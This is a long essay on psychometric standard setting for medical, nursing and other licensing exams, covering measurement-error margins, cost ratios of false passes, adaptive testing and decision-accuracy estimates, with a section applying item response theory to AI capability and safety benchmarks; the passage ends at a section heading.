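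A board that wants to allow for both the SEM and the standard error of judgment should combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, because the two errors are independent. Here that gives √(4² + 1.7²), or 4.3 marks, so adding one combined standard error puts the pass mark at 64.3. Adding the two standard errors separately puts it at 65.7, which implies a cost ratio of nearly 10 instead of 5.3.

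The standard error of judgment is also easy to underestimate. RCEM's panelists, like most, discuss their ratings and can then revise them. Discussion may well correct some mistakes, but it also moves panelists toward the view of whoever argued most forcefully, and that agreement lowers the calculated standard error even when the ratings are no more accurate.

On a clinical exam, the equivalent problem is that the cut score depends on who is examining. Homer's study of PLAB 2 covered 547 examiners and 330 different stations, each testing a medical task. It found that differences between examiners accounted for 56 percent of the variation in station cut scores, while differences between the stations themselves accounted for only 6 percent.

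Much of this averages out over 18 stations. Homer used a statistical model to estimate a "fair" cut score for each sitting, the one that examiners of average strictness would have produced. The fair cut scores averaged 47.3 percent of the marks and the real ones 46.3 percent, and the gap varied between sittings with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. After the GMC had added one SEM, the final pass mark was below the fair cut score in only 13 of the 349 sittings (4 percent). Homer concluded that adding the SEM protects the public from almost all of the false passes that leniency in the cut score would cause.

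That conclusion is narrower than it may sound. The study had no data on individual candidates, so it couldn't count false passes, and it says nothing about candidates who pass because they had a lucky day. The GMC added the SEM partly to deal with exactly that kind of luck. If some of the margin goes on correcting lenient cut scores, less is left over for it. On average, the final mark was about 2.7 points above the fair cut score, not 3.6, which is roughly three quarters of an SEM. With a flat prior, and allowing for the variation between sittings, the implied cost ratio drops from 5.3 to about 3. (Homer used an older and slightly lower definition of "borderline" throughout, so the GMC's actual marks in the later sittings were somewhat higher than these.)

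### The dispute over the GP exam

Adding one SEM works only if the SEM is correct. In November 2025, Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* reported a formal complaint from a group of psychometricians about the clinical exam that trainee GPs (family doctors) must pass to finish their training. The group includes Richard Wakeford, who helped develop the exam's two predecessors, and Julian Hancock, who chairs the written part of the UK's new medical licensing assessment.

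The exam is the Simulated Consultation Assessment (SCA), run by the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Candidates hold 12 video consultations with actors playing patients. An examiner gives each consultation three scores: one for gathering data and making a diagnosis, one for managing the patient's condition, and one for relating to others. Each candidate therefore receives 36 scores.

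The college estimates reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic based on how consistently candidates perform across the parts of an exam. According to the complaint, the college treats the 36 scores as independent parts when there are only 12. The three scores from each consultation come from one examiner watching the candidate handle one case. If the examiner is strict, or the candidate happened to see a similar patient last week, all three scores will rise or fall together. Their agreement then raises alpha as if it reflected the candidate's general ability.

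An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a 12-station exam with three scores per station has a standard deviation of 10 marks and a correct reliability of 0.70, so its SEM is 5.5 marks, and two thirds of the error variance comes from things that affect all three scores in a station equally. Alpha is 0.70 when calculated from the 12 station totals but 0.84 when calculated from the 36 separate scores, which makes the SEM appear to be only 4.0 marks. A board that added one SEM based on the higher alpha would set its pass mark 1.4 marks too low. It would think it was using a cost ratio of 5.3, but with a flat prior the real ratio would be about 3.3.

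The critics estimate that the college's pass mark is 2 to 3 marks too low, and that more than 150 candidates a year pass who would have failed with the correct calculation.

The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, replied that its statistical method differs from that of some other clinical exams but is "robust and evidence-based", and that the exam had won approval against the GMC's standards. She declined to say more while the complaint was under consideration. The college had already explained in RCGP's *Marking and results for the SCA* that it calculates reliability by domain because it designed the exam around the three domains.

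That is a good reason to report how reliable each domain is, but it doesn't fix the SEM of the total mark, which the margin depends on. In the invented example, a board could correctly calculate a separate SEM for each domain across the 12 stations. But if it then combined them as though the errors in the three domains were independent, it would get 4.1 marks for the total, still far below 5.5. The critics are right about the statistics unless the three scores from a consultation have unrelated errors, which would be surprising.

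The number of candidates this affects is less certain. Withnall's *MRCGP Annual Report covering 2024/25* counts 5,998 attempts at the exam in the year, so 150 would be 2.5 percent of them. The college's published results suggest that the number could be higher. The averages it has given are 83 or 84 out of 126, and the top mark in a sitting is usually between 112 and 122, which would fit a standard deviation of about 12. About two thirds of attempts succeed. If scores are roughly normal, raising the pass mark by 2 marks would fail about another 6 percent of attempts, or about 350 a year. The critics' lower figure may allow for people who would pass on a resit.

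But most of these people are probably competent. The disputed candidates scored a little less than one correct SEM above the required level, and with a flat prior, about four in five people in that position have true scores that meet it. Perhaps 30 of the 150 extra passes each year would be doctors who fall short, though the headline is easy to misread as saying that all 150 are incompetent.

The GMC first told Wakeford that its standards don't require a detailed explanation of how a college calculates reliability, and that this is a local process which it does not approve or quality assure. The group wrote again on November 5, 2025, accusing the GMC of abandoning its regulatory duty. The GMC replied that the letter raised "some very serious concerns" and that it was looking into the matter carefully.

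It doesn't appear to have published an answer since. In March 2026 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges issued new guidance to the colleges, *Quality assurance processes for exams* (2026), which the GMC welcomed. But that guidance followed a different set of problems, mistakes the colleges had made in marking, according to Clinical Services Journal's *GMC welcomes new guidance to strengthen quality assurance in postgraduate medical exams*.

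The dispute would have been easier to settle if the margin were public. The college's account of its marking explains borderline regression but doesn't mention an SEM, although the critics' argument only makes sense if the college adds one. Neither the college nor the trainees have an obvious reason to look for an error of this kind, because overstating the reliability makes the exam look better and lets more candidates pass.

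### Noisy exams and stacked margins

A common objection is that the method penalizes candidates for the exam's measurement error. On the invented exam, a competent candidate with a true score of 64 has only an even chance of reaching the pass mark of 64. If the board halved the SEM to 2, the pass mark would fall to 62 and the same candidate would pass 84 percent of the time.

The usual defense is that patients should not be the ones to bear the risk from a noisy exam. I think this is right but incomplete. If false passes are worse, a board that knows less about its candidates should often require a higher score, but adding a fixed number of SEMs can raise the mark too far. If the reliability of the invented exam fell from 0.84 to 0.75, the one-SEM mark would rise from 64 to 65, even though the best mark for a cost ratio of 5.3 would hardly change.

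The better remedy is to improve the exam. The working group that defended the PLAB 2 margin also noted that the exam's reliability was only about 0.65, below the widely accepted minimum of 0.8, and told the GMC to raise it, perhaps by using more or longer stations. If the spread of scores stayed the same, raising reliability from 0.65 to 0.8 would cut the SEM by about a quarter. At the time, PLAB 2 had 14 five-minute stations. It had 18 stations in the later sittings that Homer studied, and reliability averaged 0.76.

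Another objection is double counting. Panelists who worry about unsafe doctors may already have allowed for that risk when they imagined the borderline candidate. If they say 62 when they think 60 is enough, and the board then adds an SEM of 4, the pass mark is 66. That is 1.5 SEMs above the mark they think is enough, which implies a flat-prior cost ratio of 14 that nobody chose and the minutes would not show.

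PLAB 2 shows how margins can add up. *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) describes the current rules. The GMC reads each station's cut score from the regression line at a grade of 1.2, slightly above the "borderline" grade of 1. It then adds one SEM to the sum of the cut scores. Candidates must also pass a minimum number of stations, usually 9 or 10 out of 16, and the GMC rounds any fraction up.

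These rules serve different purposes. The minimum number of stations is mainly meant to stop candidates from making up for many poor stations with a few excellent ones. A higher total mark would do this less well. But each rule causes more candidates to fail. Among 32,234 candidates in 2024 and 2025, 5.9 percent reached the overall mark and failed only because they had not passed enough stations. Until January 2024, the minimum was fixed at 10 out of 16. Letting this secondary rule vary with the difficulty of the stations raised the pass rate from 59.0 to 63.7 percent, changing the result for about one candidate in 20.

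### The same margin with different cost ratios

The objection I find most convincing is that adding "one SEM" is a value judgment, though it sounds like a technical standard, and that the judgment differs from exam to exam. PLAB 2 and RCEM's written exam, both for doctors in the UK, each add one SEM. About 70 percent of PLAB 2 candidates in 2024 and 2025 reached the overall mark. If the exam's reliability is still 0.76 and the scores are roughly normal, its margin implies that a false pass is about 12 times as bad as a false fail. In RCEM's worked example, 24 percent passed. RCEM doesn't give the reliability there, but for any value between 0.85 and 0.9 the implied ratio is a little under 4.

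There may be good reasons for the difference, but probably no one intended it. The ratios differ because PLAB 2's candidates are stronger relative to their pass mark, like the group averaging 70 in the table of margins. If both bodies wanted a ratio of 5.3, PLAB 2 would need a margin of only about half an SEM, and the RCEM paper would need about 1.2 SEMs.

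## Making the test most precise at the pass mark

Every margin so far uses the exam's average SEM, but pass/fail decisions depend on the conditional SEM at the pass mark, which can be well above or below that average.

For this reason, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from three US professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), calls on test developers to report the SEM near each cut score. The 2014 edition also calls for the SEM at several other score levels, unless there is evidence that it is constant. In 2026, AERA and NCME were still inviting their members' comments on a revision.

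### How the error changes along the scale

On an exam of n one-mark questions, a candidate's score behaves roughly like the number of heads from n tosses of a biased coin. The binomial formula, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed in the 1950s, uses this to estimate the conditional SEM at a score of x:

conditional SEM = √(x(n − x)/(n − 1))

If the invented exam consists of 100 one-mark questions, the formula gives these figures:

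| Score | Binomial SEM | SEM after scaling to the exam's average of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 95 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The binomial figures are a little too high for this exam because they include the luck of getting an easy or a hard set of questions, which affects everyone who sits the same paper equally. A common correction shrinks all the figures by the same proportion until they agree with the exam's overall SEM.

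Even after the correction, the error at the pass mark of 60 is 4.4 marks. The average error is lower because most candidates score well above 60, where the error is smaller. A board that adds 4 marks and calls it one SEM is therefore adding only 0.91 of an SEM at the pass mark. With a flat prior, the implied cost ratio is 4.5 instead of 5.3. The discrepancy is small here but would be larger on an exam with a pass mark near the middle of the scale and candidates who mostly score over 90.

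### Questions that borderline candidates get right half the time

The binomial formula doesn't help a board choose questions, because it treats them all alike. Item response theory does distinguish between them. It puts the difficulty of each question (or "item") and the ability of each candidate on the same scale, and predicts the chance of a right answer from the gap between the two. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance is:

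p = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This scale is measured in logits. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent for a candidate one logit above the difficulty and 95 percent for a candidate three logits above it.

A question's information is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when the candidate has an even chance, and falls to 0.05 when the chance is 95 percent. That makes sense, because a right answer that everyone expected reveals very little. Adding up the information from all the questions gives the precision of the whole test:

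standard error = 1/√(total information)

Richer models also multiply each question's information by the square of its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

This is consistent with the binomial formula, in which the error is largest for middling scores, because that formula measures error in marks rather than ability. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, a candidate with a 60 percent chance of answering each correctly has an error of about 4.9 marks, and one with a 95 percent chance has an error of about 2.2. But one logit of ability corresponds to about 24 marks near 60 percent and fewer than 5 near 95 percent. The errors in ability are therefore 0.20 logits at 60 percent and 0.46 at 95 percent.

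Suppose a board sets its required level at 0 logits and has room for 60 questions. It could use 20 easy ones (at −3 logits), 20 medium ones (at 0) and 20 hard ones (at +3), or put all 60 at the required level.

| Candidate's ability | Standard error, mixed questions | Standard error, all questions at the required level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the required level) | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
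| 3 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Concentrating the questions at the required level cuts the chance of a wrong decision from about 10 percent to about 3 percent for a candidate half a logit away from it. The mixed exam would need 132 questions to match the second exam's precision at the required level.

Allan Birnbaum worked out the general result in the 1960s. According to *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*, by Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà, he assumed a band of abilities around the required level in which neither passing nor failing counts as a mistake. The best test then uses the most discriminating questions available, with difficulties inside that band. As the band shrinks to a single point, all the questions should have the same difficulty.

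Magnano and colleagues also show that a board can focus too narrowly on precision at the pass mark. Their example is a ten-question test with a required ability level of −0.20 logits. The standard error at that level is 0.65, close to the 0.63 of an ideal set of questions. But a ten-question test can produce only a few ability estimates. A score of 5 corresponds to −0.23 and a score of 6 to 0.20, so the pass mark has to be 6. In their simulation, candidates just above the required level, at −0.17, failed 59 percent of the time.

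The problem was the gap between neighboring scores, which in the Rasch model is always more than 4/n logits, where n is the number of questions. The gap is at least 0.4 logits with 10 questions and can be as small as 0.07 with 60. So on a very short test, finding slightly better questions may help less than adding more questions.

### Stopping when the result is clear

On a fixed-length exam, an excellent candidate answers as many questions as a borderline one. A sequential test stops once the answers settle the result, which leaves more testing time for borderline candidates.

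The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The board chooses one level slightly below the required one and another slightly above it. After each answer, the computer calculates how many times more likely the answers so far would be from a candidate at the upper level than from one at the lower level. The candidate passes once this ratio is high enough and fails once it is low enough.

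Suppose candidates at the upper level get each question right 70 percent of the time, and candidates at the lower level 50 percent. The ratio starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each wrong answer by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The stopping points depend on the error rates that the board will accept:

- pass when the ratio reaches (1 − false fail rate)/(false pass rate)
- fail when it drops to (false fail rate)/(1 − false pass rate)

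A board that is more worried about false passes than false fails might accept a false pass rate of 1 percent at the lower level and a false fail rate of 10 percent at the upper level. The candidate then passes when the ratio reaches 90 and fails when it drops to about 0.10. Fourteen right answers in a row would be enough to pass, and five wrong ones in a row to fail.

A fixed-length test with the same two error rates needs about 80 questions. The sequential test averages just under 50 for candidates at the upper level and just under 30 for those at the lower level. Candidates halfway between take about 65 on average, and some take far more, so most programs set a maximum length. When a candidate reaches that limit, the board has to decide on weaker evidence than it wanted.

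Wald's test requires the board to choose error rates, but it doesn't include a way to derive them from the harm each kind of error does. Lewis and Sheehan's *Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test* (1990) describes a test that uses those harms directly. Candidates answer questions in short blocks. After each block, the computer compares the expected harm of passing the candidate, failing them, and giving them another block, counting the cost of the extra testing. In a simulation of a professional certification exam, this halved the average test length without making the decisions less accurate.

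Suppose a false pass costs 5.3 times as much as a false fail, and another block costs a twentieth as much as a false fail. If a candidate is 99.1 percent likely to be competent, the expected harm of passing them is 0.009 × 5.3, or about 0.05. More testing could not save more than it costs, so the board should pass them. By the same reasoning, the board can fail a candidate who still has a 5 percent chance of being competent. Because a false pass costs more, the board should test longer before passing someone than before failing them.

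### The 95 percent rule on the nursing exam

The NCLEX, which nurses must pass to get a license in the United States, is one of the largest exams of this kind. Its owner, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), has given it only by computer since 1994. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability, then looks for a question they have about a 50 percent chance of getting right.

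Under the current rules in NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the exam stops once a candidate has answered the minimum number of questions and the computer can place their ability above or below the passing standard with 95 percent confidence. If that never happens, the exam continues to its maximum length. The computer then drops the 95 percent requirement and passes anyone whose final ability estimate is at or above the standard. The same rule applies to candidates who run out of time, except that those who have not answered the minimum number of questions fail.

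The exam has 85 to 150 questions. ATI (2026), a test-preparation company, notes that 15 of these are unscored questions being tried out for later exams, so a candidate answers 70 to 135 scored questions. If each is worth one mark and the candidate has an even chance of getting it right, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.24 logits after 70 questions and 0.17 after 135. For the computer to be 95 percent sure that a candidate is above the standard, the estimate must be about 0.39 logits above it after 70 scored questions or 0.28 after 135, so nearly doubling the number of scored questions reduces that margin by less than a third.

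In NCSBN's figures for 2025, the 192,916 U.S.-trained candidates taking the registered nurses' exam for the first time answered an average of 103 questions. About 59 percent answered the minimum number and 20.5 percent answered the maximum. NCSBN estimates that 90 percent of the results would be the same if the candidates immediately retook the exam with different questions.

The 95 percent rule doesn't favor either kind of error, and the maximum-length rule passes a candidate whose estimate is exactly at the standard. With a flat prior, that means a cost ratio of 1. Some caution may be built into the passing standard itself, which NCSBN raised in steps from −0.42 logits before April 1998 to 0 in 2013 and kept there in April 2026. But a nursing regulator that believed a false pass was several times as bad as a false fail would have good reason to fail some candidates who reach the maximum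 length with an estimate barely above the standard.

The NCLEX also doesn't follow Birnbaum's advice to put every question at the required level. A strong candidate gets hard questions because the 95 percent rule depends on how precisely the test estimates that candidate's ability. Wald's test compares two ability levels near the pass mark, so it works better with questions near that difficulty, whatever the candidate's ability.

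### Costs of concentrating on the pass mark

A test with all its questions at the pass mark ranks the best candidates poorly. In the 60-question example, the error for someone three logits above the required level rose from 0.41 to 0.61. This matters little if the results are used only to issue licenses, but more if employers or universities also use them. NCSBN never reports scores.

Choosing questions only for how informative they are can make the exam too narrow. The most informative questions might nearly all be about drug doses, and a nurse who knows drug doses could still be dangerous in other ways. The NCLEX therefore has quotas for each topic. For registered nurses, for example, 13 to 19 percent of the questions are on drugs and intravenous therapies, and 10 to 16 percent are on safety and preventing infection. The computer picks the topic first and then an informative question within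 it, which keeps the exam broad but makes it somewhat less precise.

Security is harder to judge. If every candidate gets the same few questions near the mark, those questions are worth memorizing and selling. NCSBN's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* lists less exposure of the questions as a benefit of the method, and the exam never repeats a question that a candidate saw on an earlier attempt. But these protections depend on a large pool of questions, and NCSBN has to try out each question on many candidates before it can count toward a result.

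### AI tasks on either side of a threshold

AI developers often test models on suites of tasks chosen for breadth, with no particular threshold in mind. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and a model exactly at the capability threshold would have a 99 percent chance on 60 of them, a 1 percent chance on 30 and an even chance on the other 10. It would score about 65 percent, so the suite would not look saturated. But the suite would provide only as much information about that model as 14 even-chance tasks. A model one logit more capable would score only about 68 percent.

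Since 2025, researchers have increasingly fitted item response models to AI benchmarks, mostly to save money. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. They dropped 188 of the 5,255 questions because these had no usable answers or drew the same response from every model. On several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost.

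Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested adaptive selection on six benchmarks. On those where it could reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of models with a correlation above 0.90, it reduced the amount of testing by at least 80 percent, and on one of them by 99.9 percent. For general capability tests, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites reductions of up to 90 percent from a similar method by Li and colleagues.

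These savings are impressive, but they don't show that ten questions are enough to determine whether a model is above a threshold. The two safety studies measured how well a short test recovers a benchmark's full score or its ranking of models. A test could do both well and still be unreliable near a given threshold. Some methods choose tasks in a way that is wrong for this purpose. The one in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), for example, covers the range from easy to hard because it is designed to estimate the score on the whole benchmark.

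Adaptive selection also changes what a pass rate means. If the computer keeps choosing tasks that the AI model has an even chance of passing, weak and strong models will both pass about half of them. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tests an AI agent this way, so it uses a fitted statistical model to estimate the pass rate on the full set of tasks instead of using the raw pass rate. A developer whose trigger is "60 percent of tasks" would need to do the same or restate the trigger as a level of ability.

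Saturation is a harder problem. On one benchmark of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95 percent of the time, yet the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues, who report this result, take it as evidence that item response theory can separate models that look equally safe. It can to some extent, since a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. But the estimates at the top of the range depend on a few prompts, and no statistical model can supply the missing information.

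The benchmark in that study closest to a dangerous-capability test is the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to bioweapons. Correct answers count as unsafe, and no model scored above 95 percent for safety. A few questions carried most of the information, making it the most uneven of the six benchmarks. But only 29 models took it, and the researchers set aside 10 for checking, which left 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of every question. By comparison, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that metabench, a project on general benchmarks, had more than 5,000 model records.

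Small samples make the questions that seem best look better than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating questions using one half, and checked them on the other. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28 percent of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68 percent. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortened benchmarks, warns that adaptive estimates are also unstable when a few questions carry very large weights. If repeated runs disagree, it recommends several remedies, including running the full benchmark.

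Capability thresholds pose an even more basic difficulty. NCSBN can try out new questions on thousands of people, some above the passing standard and some below. AI developers may have no model that is clearly above the threshold. If every existing model fails a task, developers know that it is hard but not how hard, so they can't tell whether a model at the threshold would succeed about half the time or almost never. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that adaptive methods usually need a bank of questions whose difficulty is already known, and that such a bank may not exist for new or safety-critical tasks.

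Developers could instead estimate difficulty by giving the tasks to novices and experts. This would help most where the threshold refers to human skill, but tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Until there is a better way to calibrate such tasks, relying on ten carefully chosen ones would probably be a mistake. A safer approach is to write many new tasks as close to the threshold as experts can judge, vary them enough to cover the skills involved, and run all of them. Developers should also keep the tasks private, because a model trained on them could pass without the ability they are supposed to measure.

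## Estimating how many pass and fail decisions are wrong

A better exam leads to fewer wrong pass and fail decisions. The board can't count those that remain because it never sees anyone's true score, but it can estimate how many there are, usually from the results of a single sitting.

### Accuracy, consistency and kappa

Classification accuracy is the share of candidates who get the same result they would get if they were graded on their true scores. On the invented exam, with a pass mark of 60, 813 of every 1,000 candidates pass correctly and 110 fail correctly, so the accuracy is 92.3 percent.

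Classification consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of the exam. On the invented exam, 787 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both versions, 104 would fail both, and 109 would pass one and fail the other, so the consistency is 89.1 percent. This is lower than the accuracy because consistency compares two scores that both contain measurement error, whereas accuracy compares one such score with an error-free true score.

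Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Two exams that each passed 84.1 percent of candidates at random would agree about 73.3 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (consistency − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the invented exam, kappa is (0.891 − 0.733)/(1 − 0.733), or 0.59. A kappa of 0 means the two versions agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The same correction for chance works for accuracy.

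None of these figures accounts for validity problems, such as needlessly difficult English in an arithmetic exam, because those problems also distort the true scores.

### Calculating the errors from one sitting

Testing everyone twice would measure consistency directly, but candidates remember the first exam, as Wolkowitz and Smith (2024) point out in *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*. The calculation from one sitting has four steps:

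1. Estimate how the true scores are spread. On the invented exam, their variance is 84, so their standard deviation is 9.2 marks.
2. For each true score, use the SEM to calculate the chance of passing, p.
3. Calculate the chance of a right decision, which is p for qualified candidates and 1 − p for unqualified ones. The chance of getting the same result twice is p² + (1 − p)².
4. Multiply these chances by the number of candidates at each true score, and add up the results.

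With normal curves for the true scores and the errors, five points on the scale look like this:

| True score | Candidates per 1,000 | Chance of passing | Chance of a right decision | Chance of the same result twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 6 | 2% | 98% | 96% |
| 56 | 14 | 16% | 84% | 73% |
| 60 | 24 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 35 | 84% | 84% | 73% |
| 68 | 42 | 98% | 98% | 96% |

About two of the 14 candidates with a true score of 56 pass when they should fail, and about six of the 35 with a true score of 64 fail when they should pass. Adding up the errors across all true scores gives the 28 false passes and 49 false fails per 1,000 for this exam.

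### What the main methods assume

In 1976, Huynh and Subkoviak each published a method that uses scores from a single sitting. Hanson and Brennan made Huynh's method more flexible in 1990, and Livingston and Lewis extended it in 1995 to exams with essays or partial credit. *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* (Rudner, 2001) and *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (Lee, 2008) present methods based on item response theory.

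| Method | Source of the true scores | Model of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Huynh | A beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 100 percent) fitted to the whole group | Each question is like a coin toss, with the same chance of success on every question |
| Subkoviak | Each candidate's own score, sometimes moved toward the group's average | Coin tosses |
| Hanson and Brennan | A beta distribution with adjustable end points | Coin tosses, or a version that allows for questions of different difficulty |
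| Livingston and Lewis | A beta distribution, after converting the exam to an equivalent number of right-or-wrong questions | Coin tosses |
| Rudner | A distribution of ability, from a pilot sample or an assumed normal curve | A normal curve whose width depends on the candidate's ability |
| Lee | A distribution of ability, or each candidate's estimated ability | The chance of each answer under the fitted item response model |

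The Livingston and Lewis method is among the most widely used. Its formula treats the invented exam as equivalent to 126 equally difficult right-or-wrong questions. Programs without specialist software can use a simpler method that Wolkowitz published in 2021. It puts a 95 percent confidence interval around each observed score, uses the interval to estimate the chance that someone with that score would get the same pass or fail decision again, and averages these estimates over all candidates. Wolkowitz and Smith found that it gave similar results to the Livingston and Lewis method, including on skewed data.

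Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, compared estimates from several methods with actual results. They split an 80-question exam into two equivalent halves and scored 3,000 candidates on each. With a pass rate of about 30 percent, 87.0 percent of the candidates got the same result on both halves. The estimates from a single half were close but slightly too low, at 83.7 to 86.5 percent. However, everyone answered both halves in one session, so the comparison couldn't detect differences from day to day. The methods put accuracy at 88 to 90 percent, but those estimates can't be checked in a similar way because nobody knows the true scores.

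The definition of a repeat exam can matter as much as the formula. On a mathematics test that 500 students took, Lee estimated the consistency at about 88 percent with item response theory and 85.5 percent with the Livingston and Lewis method. Item response theory assumes that the second exam would have questions of exactly the same difficulty. The coin-toss model allows for the luck of getting an easier or harder set, so it gives a higher estimate of error.

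### High accuracy with a high rate of false passes

Rudner simulated a 50-question exam on which 59 percent of candidates were competent. It had a reliability of 0.92 and made the right decision 88.5 percent of the time. Yet 8.5 percent of the competent candidates failed, and 15.8 percent of the incompetent ones passed. (The 0.92 appears to be the correlation between observed and true scores. The standard error he gives implies a reliability of about 0.87.)

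When Rudner lowered the pass mark slightly, accuracy fell by one percentage point, to 87.5 percent, but the share of incompetent candidates who passed rose from 15.8 to 23.8 percent. If a false pass is 5.3 times as bad as a false fail, lowering the pass mark increased the total harm from wrong decisions by 38 percent.

Rudner calls it misguided to lower the pass mark because of measurement error, since errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. But a board may still have reason to move the mark if it thinks wrong passes are worse than wrong fails, or the reverse.

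Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so choosing the most accurate pass mark means setting the cost ratio at 1. On the invented exam, raising the mark from 58.1 to 62.5 lowers accuracy from 93.1 to 88.8 percent, but it cuts total harm by more than a third for a board with a cost ratio of 5.3.

AI models with similar accuracy can also make very different mistakes. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight language models on questions about whether someone could take another dose of an over-the-counter medicine. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 53.0 and 54.3 percent, but their false approval rates were 14.0 and 48.2 percent.

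### Exams that few people fail

A high accuracy rate can overstate how much an exam helps. If 95 percent of candidates are competent, a board can achieve 95 percent accuracy by passing everyone without an exam. On the invented exam, 86.2 percent of candidates are competent, so the exam's 92.3 percent accuracy is only about 6 percentage points better than passing everyone.

The estimated accuracy of 29 teacher certification tests ranged from 82.7 to 99.9 percent, and their estimated consistency ranged from 76.0 to 99.9 percent. Both figures were higher on tests where the average score was further from the pass mark. A test near the top of the range might be very precise, or it might have had few borderline candidates.

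Kappa partly corrects for this, but it can be low even when agreement is high. In an example from Wolkowitz and Smith, 90 of 100 candidates pass twice, five fail twice and five get different results. Agreement is 95 percent, but kappa is only 0.64. They call this a paradox and say it is one reason licensing exams rarely use kappa. Still, the low kappa reflects a real weakness, which is that a fail is much less repeatable than a pass. Of the eight candidates who fail the first time, three pass the second time.

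Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a clinical one. Seven students failed at least one exam. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, but kappa for the overall result was only 0.49 for accuracy and 0.47 for consistency. They recommend looking at the whole two-by-two table of outcomes, because any single index leaves out important information.

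A board should at least report how many unqualified candidates pass and how many qualified ones fail. On the invented exam, 20 percent of the unqualified candidates pass (28 of 138) and 6 percent of the qualified ones fail (49 of 862). The board can then multiply the number of each error by the harm it does. The professional *Standards*, in the passage that Wolkowitz and Smith quote, call only for an estimate of consistency, which treats a change from pass to fail the same as a change from fail to pass.

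### Accuracy, reliability and the length of an exam

Exam boards often make an exam long enough to reach a reliability of 0.8 or more. Schauber and Homer (2025), in *Challenging the norm*, argue that the accuracy of the decisions is a better guide when the only outcome is pass or fail. If a class has learned the material well and everyone scores far above the pass mark, the scores will be close together and the reliability may be near zero, even though every decision is right.

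One study used results from 15 medical exams at the University of Oslo to create 52,500 artificial exams by drawing questions at random. These had 20 to 150 questions and pass marks from 40 to 80 percent. The estimated accuracy of pass and fail decisions had a correlation of only 0.28 with reliability. Changing the pass mark had almost no effect on reliability but a large effect on accuracy. A 20-question exam that 1 percent of students failed had a higher estimated accuracy than a 150-question exam that 46 percent failed.

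Tests needed about 100 questions to reach a reliability of 0.8. Fifty questions were typically enough for 95 percent accuracy when no more than 5 percent of students failed, but when 18 percent failed, even 150 questions gave only about 90 percent accuracy.

Schauber and Homer suggest that schools like Oslo's consider cutting their exams from 100 questions to 80, so that question writers can concentrate on quality. That may be sensible, but 95 percent accuracy is a weak argument for a 50-question exam, because if 5 percent of students are unqualified, passing everyone is just as accurate. Before shortening its exam, a school should check how the change would affect the share of unqualified students who pass. Schauber and Homer also say that boards need to consider the balance between the two errors, and that an exam must remain long enough to cover the subject.

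### Programs with few candidates

A program that certifies 12 people a year would make about one wrong decision a year if its exam were like the invented one. But 12 scores are too few to give a dependable estimate of the spread of true scores or the exam's reliability. Margolis and colleagues say that no method, old or new, solves this satisfactorily. An American accreditation standard lets programs with too few candidates instead describe the procedures that make their decisions "reasonable and fair". Margolis and colleagues think the field can do better, and suggest that until programs have more data, they at least show that they ask enough questions on each important topic.

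Bootstrapping may also help. Brennan and Wan (2004) developed a version for exams that candidates take only once, and describe it as easy to use however complex the exam is. A computer creates many artificial exams by drawing at random from the questions a candidate answered, and counts how often the result changes. This works even for one candidate. But it estimates the consistency of decisions rather than their accuracy, because it treats the observed score as the true score. Someone who was lucky in the real exam will be equally lucky, on average, in the artificial ones.

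A small testing program can also calculate error rates for particular true scores. Suppose its exam has 100 right-or-wrong questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the pass mark is 60. A candidate who could answer 55 percent of the pool would pass about 18 percent of the time, and one who could answer 65 percent would fail about 12 percent of the time. For a given true score, the error rate depends only on the number of questions and the pass mark, so the program can calculate it without data from other candidates.

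### AI models and the missing population

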